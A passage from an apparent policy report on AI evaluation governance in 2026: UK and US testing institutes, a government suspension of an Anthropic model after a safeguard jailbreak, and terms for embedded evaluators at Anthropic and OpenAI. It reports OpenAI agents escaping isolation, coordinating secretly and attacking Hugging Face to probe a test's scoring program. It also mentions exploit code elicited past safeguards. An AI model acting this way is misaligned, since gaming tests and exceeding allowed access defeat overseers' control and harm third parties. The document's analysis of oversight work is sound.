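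Laufer and his co-authors find that stronger standards for both companies can leave each better off than with no regulation. The standards work as a commitment, since each company knows the other must meet them.

The model supports the EU's decision to regulate developers as well as the companies that use their AI models. It is less directly relevant to safety research because it concerns safety investment as a whole. But if developers left safety work to their customers, the work would probably suffer because customers have less access to the AI models. A company that adapts an AI model through an ordinary account can test its behavior, but usually cannot examine its training data or internal workings.

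## Government testing and release control in the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American governments each have an institute that tests frontier models before release, but neither can make a developer cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more money and staff than the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and some of its findings reach the public. CAISI changed leaders twice in 2026 and stopped publishing in June. That month the US government also imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its users.

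### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is about three years old. It has no power to police developers, who give it their models voluntarily. A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. Its more than 100 technical staff came from universities, AI safety organisations and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join.

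Taxpayers fund AISI, so it can criticise a company without losing income. But a developer that disliked its conclusions could stop giving it access to new models.

AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. The columnist writes that staff privately discuss concerns about new AI systems, and that many want more government intervention. The agreements probably make developers more willing to share unreleased models, but they also keep some of the people who have seen the most evidence out of the public debate.

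Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, shows how AISI's work becomes public. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic let AISI, the US government and several private organisations try to defeat the model's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks such as cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that these testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total, but does not give AISI's share. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

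They did find smaller weaknesses. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the card for Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, lists multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. So does OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. The public therefore learned of these weaknesses from cards written by the companies whose models had them.

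Neither card lists a vulnerability found by CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI is better at the work, but CAISI may have reported problems privately, so the cards are not a reliable measure of what each institute found.

### The US centre and its changing mission

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its mission. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the department's announcement, referring to what he called censorship and regulation in the name of national security. The centre became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

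CAISI's duties now include assessing American and foreign AI systems and looking for hidden flaws in adversaries' systems, according to NIST. It must also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In late 2026 it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it was still called CAISI during most of that year's disputes.

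Hatheway argues that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. She also objects that CAISI concentrates on national security risks and leaves out subjects such as privacy. Her criticism is about CAISI's position between government and industry, and she gives no example of CAISI softening a finding.

CAISI has had good access to models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three new agreements with developers. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, which let evaluators measure what a model could do rather than how often it refused. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

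The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times.

CAISI has much less money than AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million, slightly more than a sixth of AISI's. The figures differ because Transformer includes half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spending over two years.

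Reports also differ on what happened to Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher whom the Commerce Department chose to lead CAISI in April 2026. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, and according to the Wall Street Journal, White House officials asked him to resign within days. Some officials blamed his removal on the administration's feud with Anthropic. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

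If Burns did lose the job for having worked for Anthropic, other researchers from the company have reason not to apply. That would hurt CAISI, because few people outside the companies have experience with frontier models.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

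Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos models and could not even communicate with other agencies. Ball notes that the essay does not represent the views of OpenAI, which had its own model waiting for wider release.

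Two other accounts contradict the claim that all work stopped. The Wall Street Journal's sources said in June that CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with agencies, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing and research had continued. CAISI may have received a shorter or partial order to stop work, but the halt to publication is much better documented.

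### The executive order and the end of public reports

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

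Under the order, a developer can ask whether its new model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber abilities exceed a threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on this process does not authorise mandatory licensing.

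*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The order's maximum of 30 days is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice recommends as a minimum for most external tests.

The agencies in charge may also struggle to staff the process. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

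Soon after the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried the order out. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for strengthening CAISI. Developers had their own reason to prefer CAISI, since security officials might judge a model dangerous and delay its release.

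The halt continued past the order's 60-day deadline at the start of August. CAISI had still not resumed publication in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this will let officials alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

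The halt also ended research that did not need a developer's consent. CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including one on 1 May 2026, and found significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's open models. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI had no contract with DeepSeek limiting what it could say about them.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a government directive suspending access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive,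 according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

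The administration considered this very serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable's users the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denies this and says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

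If Anthropic is right, the Amazon method gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while it was trying to get its product back on the market. Amazon's findings would help outsiders judge Anthropic's claim, but an Amazon spokesperson said the company does not share details of its security discussions with governments.

CAISI was well placed to settle the dispute because it had tested Fable's safeguards both before and after Anthropic improved them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could not publish its assessments, so the public learned of this one from Anthropic, the company it was assessing. Transformer reports that CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that this apparently had little influence on the decision.

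Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

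External safety researchers who used Fable through ordinary accounts lost access along with every other customer. Anthropic does not explain in either post what happened to evaluators with separate agreements. The directive as worded would have barred AISI's British staff and Anthropic's own foreign safety researchers. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that "expert safety researchers" were continuing to test Fable's defences, but it did not identify them or explain how they had access.

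The episode could also affect research after access returned. A researcher who began measuring Fable's safeguards on 10 June would have found different ones in July, because Anthropic had added the new classifier. Such changes make results harder to repeat, although Anthropic announced this one and described its effect.

Developers may also become warier of outside testers, since one report helped to take a major product off the market within days of its release. Anthropic, at least in public, became more open to outside testing. It launched a HackerOne programme for researchers to report new cyber jailbreaks in Fable. It also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, as well as staff and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. The staff and computing power would help an agency as small as CAISI, but would also make it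 more dependent on a company it tests.

### GPT-5.6 and the missing standard

Later in June, according to Ball, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be available only to a small set of US companies, at the government's request. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it. Neither account cites a published standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet.

Ball, in Hyperdimensional, argues that the executive order created a licensing system in practice, despite its voluntary language. In his view, nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. He expected officials to refuse every general release of a model at least as capable as Mythos until they had a standard, and warned that the standard might be secret because the order relies on classified tests.

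The government used export controls in the Fable case, so that case does not show that the executive order created this power. The GPT-5.6 case fits Ball's argument better. OpenAI had no formal duty to hold the model back, but refusing the government's request would have looked risky so soon after Fable's withdrawal. Ball does not dismiss the government's worries about dangerous models, and he warned about the same risks while he worked at the White House.

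Anthropic also complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scoring system based on the following questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond tools that are already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone obtain the technique?

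On Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same thing. On the administration's account, it would score high on the first two because it gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. A scoring system alone would not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about what the method could do. A published CAISI report might have helped to establish that.

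Restricting releases can also slow safety work. Ball argues that developers learn how to improve safeguards from large-scale use, and they learn less when only a few companies can use a model. Researchers outside those companies may be unable to test the model at all. But in a wide release, the public bears the risk while the developer learns, which is a good reason to give testers access first.

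### The argument over classified testing

A good test of hacking ability may use real weaknesses in software or infrastructure, and publishing it could help attackers. Keeping tests secret also makes it less likely that a model will learn the answers from its training data. The NSA can draw on intelligence about foreign hackers that a civilian agency may not have. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who wrote to the White House about the halt to CAISI's reports, supports a role for the NSA because of its cybersecurity expertise. He also worries that adversaries will steal American AI technology or corrupt the data used to train it.

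The objection is that other researchers cannot check classified results or build on them. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can complete eight of ten simulated break-ins. A university researcher who learns only that the model is "covered" cannot tell how hard the break-ins were, how many attempts the model had, or whether ordinary monitoring software would have caught it. If she develops a better defence, she cannot test it against the same break-ins.

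The executive order provides for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it gives researchers no way to apply for access. Budd reads it as leaving decisions about sharing to the NSA's director, although the wording could mean that the director decides only which models are covered. During the H5N1 dispute, a plan to share sensitive details only with researchers who needed them proved unworkable, partly because no agency would run it. Classified AI testing will have the same problem unless some agency agrees to vet researchers and give them the results.

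A government agency can keep dangerous tests secret and still publish other findings. CAISI published reports while its agreements allowed classified testing. AISI has close links to the security services. It works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Some of AISI's findings still appear in system cards. An agency could publish a model's overall results and keep the individual attacks secret.

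The security argument is weakest for CAISI's work on other subjects. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A report on whether a chatbot repeats propaganda would be of little use to someone planning a cyberattack.

### How the two institutes compare

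| Condition | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary; tested Mythos early and Fable 5's safeguards before release | Voluntary; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Freedom to publish | Some findings appear in developers' system cards; strict non-disclosure agreements for staff | No public reports since June 2026 |
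| Independent money | About £66 million a year from the government | $10 million a year from the government, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
| Protection from reprisal | Staff share concerns in private | First choice of head in 2026 lost the job within days; former officials speak anonymously to protect current staff |
| Time and compute | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's staff; Anthropic has promised computing power for government testing |

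The American centre's greatest disadvantage is its limited freedom to publish; outside researchers can no longer read its reports. It has had enough access to do valuable work, and Transformer describes its staff as among the strongest technical experts in Washington. Its lack of money is also serious, but doubling the budget would not fix the problem if the reports stayed secret.

Congress has considered strengthening CAISI's legal status and funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its funding to $20 million and write its existing role into law, which would make it harder for an administration to sideline CAISI. A draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent organisations to audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. To protect CAISI's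 value to other researchers, Congress would also need to give it a right to publish that White House officials could not suspend.

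## Access and publication rights of evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Both companies had given METR their most capable internal models and some non-public evidence in February and March. Embedded evaluators can see far more than a researcher with an ordinary account, but the developer may still have the right to redact their reports. The evidence on how this works comes from documented events and published terms, not measured effects.

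### The Hugging Face investigation

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

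METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, investigated the incident. Both published reports on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked rather than at stealing the answers.

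A researcher with an ordinary account could not have discovered any of this. METR was able to publish detailed figures about OpenAI's internal test, along with its own interpretation of the agents' behaviour. METR labels the investigation a partnership in its list of *Featured Research*, so OpenAI cooperated. But the attack was already public by then, and a developer in that position has less to lose by letting outsiders in, so the case is weak evidence of how much a developer would reveal when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

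### What the companies promised in September

In a 12 September essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that OpenAI would match it.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the signatories' pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the Accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

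A promise to work with an outside evaluator does not specify what the evaluator may see and publish. Altman's pledge was more demanding because it concerned employee-level access. OpenAI later said its agreements with evaluators fulfilled its commitments under the Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

### Four sets of terms

The table compares four arrangements from 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered only Anthropic. Anthropic announced its embedded scheme on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Zvi Mowshowitz examines these agreements in his newsletter,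 thezvi.

| | METR's report on four companies | METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | Top tier of Anthropic's scheme | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether AI agents used inside the companies could deliberately cause harm | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | A separate topic for each evaluator |
| Time and staff | 16 February to 16 March | 12 August to 29 October; the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Six METR researchers | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
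| Access | Most capable internal models and some non-public evidence | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, records and staff chosen to fit each topic |
| Payment | None, but free access and tokens | None, but free tokens | None for METR | None for METR |
| Redaction right | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
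| Evaluator's right to respond | METR noted where redacted evidence mattered | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on it | METR can describe the removals and dispute the reasons for them | Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions |

Companies measure and sell the use of a model in units of text called tokens. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it also uses the free tokens for research and engineering.

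### How METR handled four companies at once

For a report published in May, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm there. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. This text can show a plan that does not appear in the final answer.

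METR wrote a private report for each company. In posts reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, it explained that it needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public evidence, but that they had no editorial control. METR also said that it told readers wherever redacted information was important to its conclusions.

METR acknowledged that preserving its relations with the companies had affected some of its judgement calls in the report. This influence did not require any company to use its redaction right. METR takes no money from developers but, like AISI, depends on their goodwill for access to their next models. The admission does not show that METR softened any particular finding, and it is consistent with METR's policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest.

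METR's report also assessed only how close agents were to taking over directly and quickly, not whether they might weaken human control in slower or less obvious ways. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report, quotes METR as excluding "all forms of indirect undermining of human control".

### What METR learned about Anthropic's speed

If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, safety researchers will have less time to study each new model. Outsiders have trouble measuring this speedup because a company may use its best models internally for months before releasing them. METR therefore spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice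 as Fast* (2026).

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. When it included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

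After weighing the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress may have been unusually slow during the earlier period, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

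METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic now makes two years of its old progress every year, and AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year. Employees mostly used AI as an assistant rather than leaving it to do research alone.

Those employees estimated their own gains to be much higher. In informal Slack polls, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

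METR's access improved the estimate. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The result also surprised Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

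METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August Anthropic published a risk report that described a significant speed-up from AI, though still less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall effect might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

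The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure closer to 1.5. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only someone who had seen both versions could have identified the difference.

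METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra took the stronger view that Anthropic had already crossed its safety framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

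### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and did so extensively. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but it reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of information is missing.

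Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was worried about.

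The safety part of this argument is plausible. If a research method has doubled Anthropic's speed, a detailed description could help a less careful rival do the same. But Anthropic would have the same commercial reason to hide the method even if publishing it were harmless, and it was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. Readers cannot tell from the published report whether a given redaction protects the public or only the company.

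Redaction does more damage when the evidence is ambiguous, because other researchers cannot look for an interpretation that the evaluator missed. Much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's own were unsure how to combine them. METR acknowledged that the report is not transparent enough about its evidence and that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

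METR looked for obstacles to further progress and found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress during the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. An economist who expects a data shortage to slow Anthropic down soon can read METR's conclusion but cannot check how METR dealt with that possibility.

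An outside party can judge a developer's redactions without revealing the redacted material. METR (2026) did this in March, when Anthropic gave it the complete version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR then assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. For the November assessment, a second evaluator could similarly check METR's interpretation of the withheld evidence. That would reduce the public's dependence on one organisation, although Anthropic would have to give more people access.

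### Anthropic's three tiers

McCandlish said the November assessment began well before Anthropic's embedded scheme and was separate from it. METR did both pieces of work, but under different redaction rules.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams.

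At this tier, Anthropic has given up the right to block publication. It may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged advice or details of a model's architecture. METR can describe what kind of information it removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. In the November assessment, Anthropic could remove a staffing figure simply because it was not public, whereas under the embedded scheme it would need to show that the figure belonged to one of the permitted categories.

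It is less clear whether the scheme would have let METR publish the evidence that Anthropic removed in November. Details of a model's architecture may help explain why research is speeding up, and Anthropic could remove much of the same material by reading that category broadly. METR's right to object would be more valuable in such a dispute, because METR could tell readers that it thought Anthropic had removed too much.

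Anthropic also encourages its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could bring out concerns that nobody has written down. But California's SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR something that embarrasses the company depends on the company's goodwill.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent and expert, and says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It is working with the consulting firm Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice.

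Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he writes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of examiners and an established process, while METR's researchers must design their own tests and keep up with the records of a large company. Krell would still rather have the scheme than not, and he suggests judging it by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

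METR also lacks the authority of bank inspectors, who work for a regulator that can give orders. It can report a problem to the public, but it cannot make Anthropic fix it. Its strongest sanction is to leave and explain why, as far as its agreement allows.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI divided its first phase of embedded evaluation among four organisations. It says it will give them some of the internal resources its own researchers have, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). The initial work focuses on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use.

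Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. For four months, a team of six will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. It will test the following claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
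- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

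Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system missed several attempts at subversion. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing errors and careless remarks, but it is most restrictive when an employee knows about something that left no written record.

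METR's agreement covers misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outcomes and not others. Within that run, METR can choose its priorities and design its own experiments. However, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

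Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right behaviour. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct problems. It will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the extra help. Such research can make models safer without giving the public an independent assessment of them.

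Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he argues that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. No evaluator will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the terms as a retreat from the pledge.

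Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, calls METR's scope "extremely narrow". He still considers the four collaborations reasonable, and good if OpenAI treats them as a first step towards broader evaluations.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says it developed the procedures with input from the evaluators. It says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that there are no standard terms yet for embedded evaluation. These are fair reasons to begin with a limited scope, particularly for a company that had recently lost control of its own agents, but they are weaker reasons to exclude OpenAI's compliance with its safety commitments, since an evaluator could examine much of that without access to a dangerous model.

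On the published terms, OpenAI has probably met the general promise in the Accord but had not met Altman's pledge by late November. Its agreements are with four organisations with different methods, and these are less likely to share a blind spot than the six people from one organisation in Anthropic's scheme. This is an advantage only if each of the four can see enough to do its work well.

### How much assurance the evaluators can give

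In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1, the lowest, is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems. AAL-4 is continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. The levels in between require progressively deeper access and stronger evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

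These levels were not written for the four arrangements, so any placement is approximate.

| Arrangement | Approximate level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | AAL-1 | One month's assessment, based largely on what each company provided |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | AAL-1, with unusually deep access | Rich internal data, but a fixed period and a single subject |
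| Top tier of Anthropic's scheme | Approaching AAL-2 | Covers incidents and company practices as well as models |
| OpenAI's agreements | AAL-1 | Short projects on separate topics |

None of the arrangements comes close to AAL-4. An evaluator that wants to rule out deception must be able to check that the records it receives are complete. Otherwise, it could verify every test result a company supplies without knowing that someone left out the worst one. METR's team in Anthropic's top tier has a better chance of noticing such an omission because it can use internal tools and talk freely with staff. OpenAI's evaluators would find it harder because they lack access to Slack and face limits on whom they can interview.

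The levels describe how confident the evaluator can be, which may differ greatly from how much the public can check. Transluce could be very confident in a result about one of OpenAI's internal models and still be unable to publish it. An agreement that raised an evaluator's access to AAL-2 but kept the redaction right Anthropic had in November would mostly help the evaluator and the developer. To help other safety researchers as much, the agreement would also need to limit redactions to narrow categories and let the evaluator dispute them in public.

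## Who pays for outside evaluation and safety research

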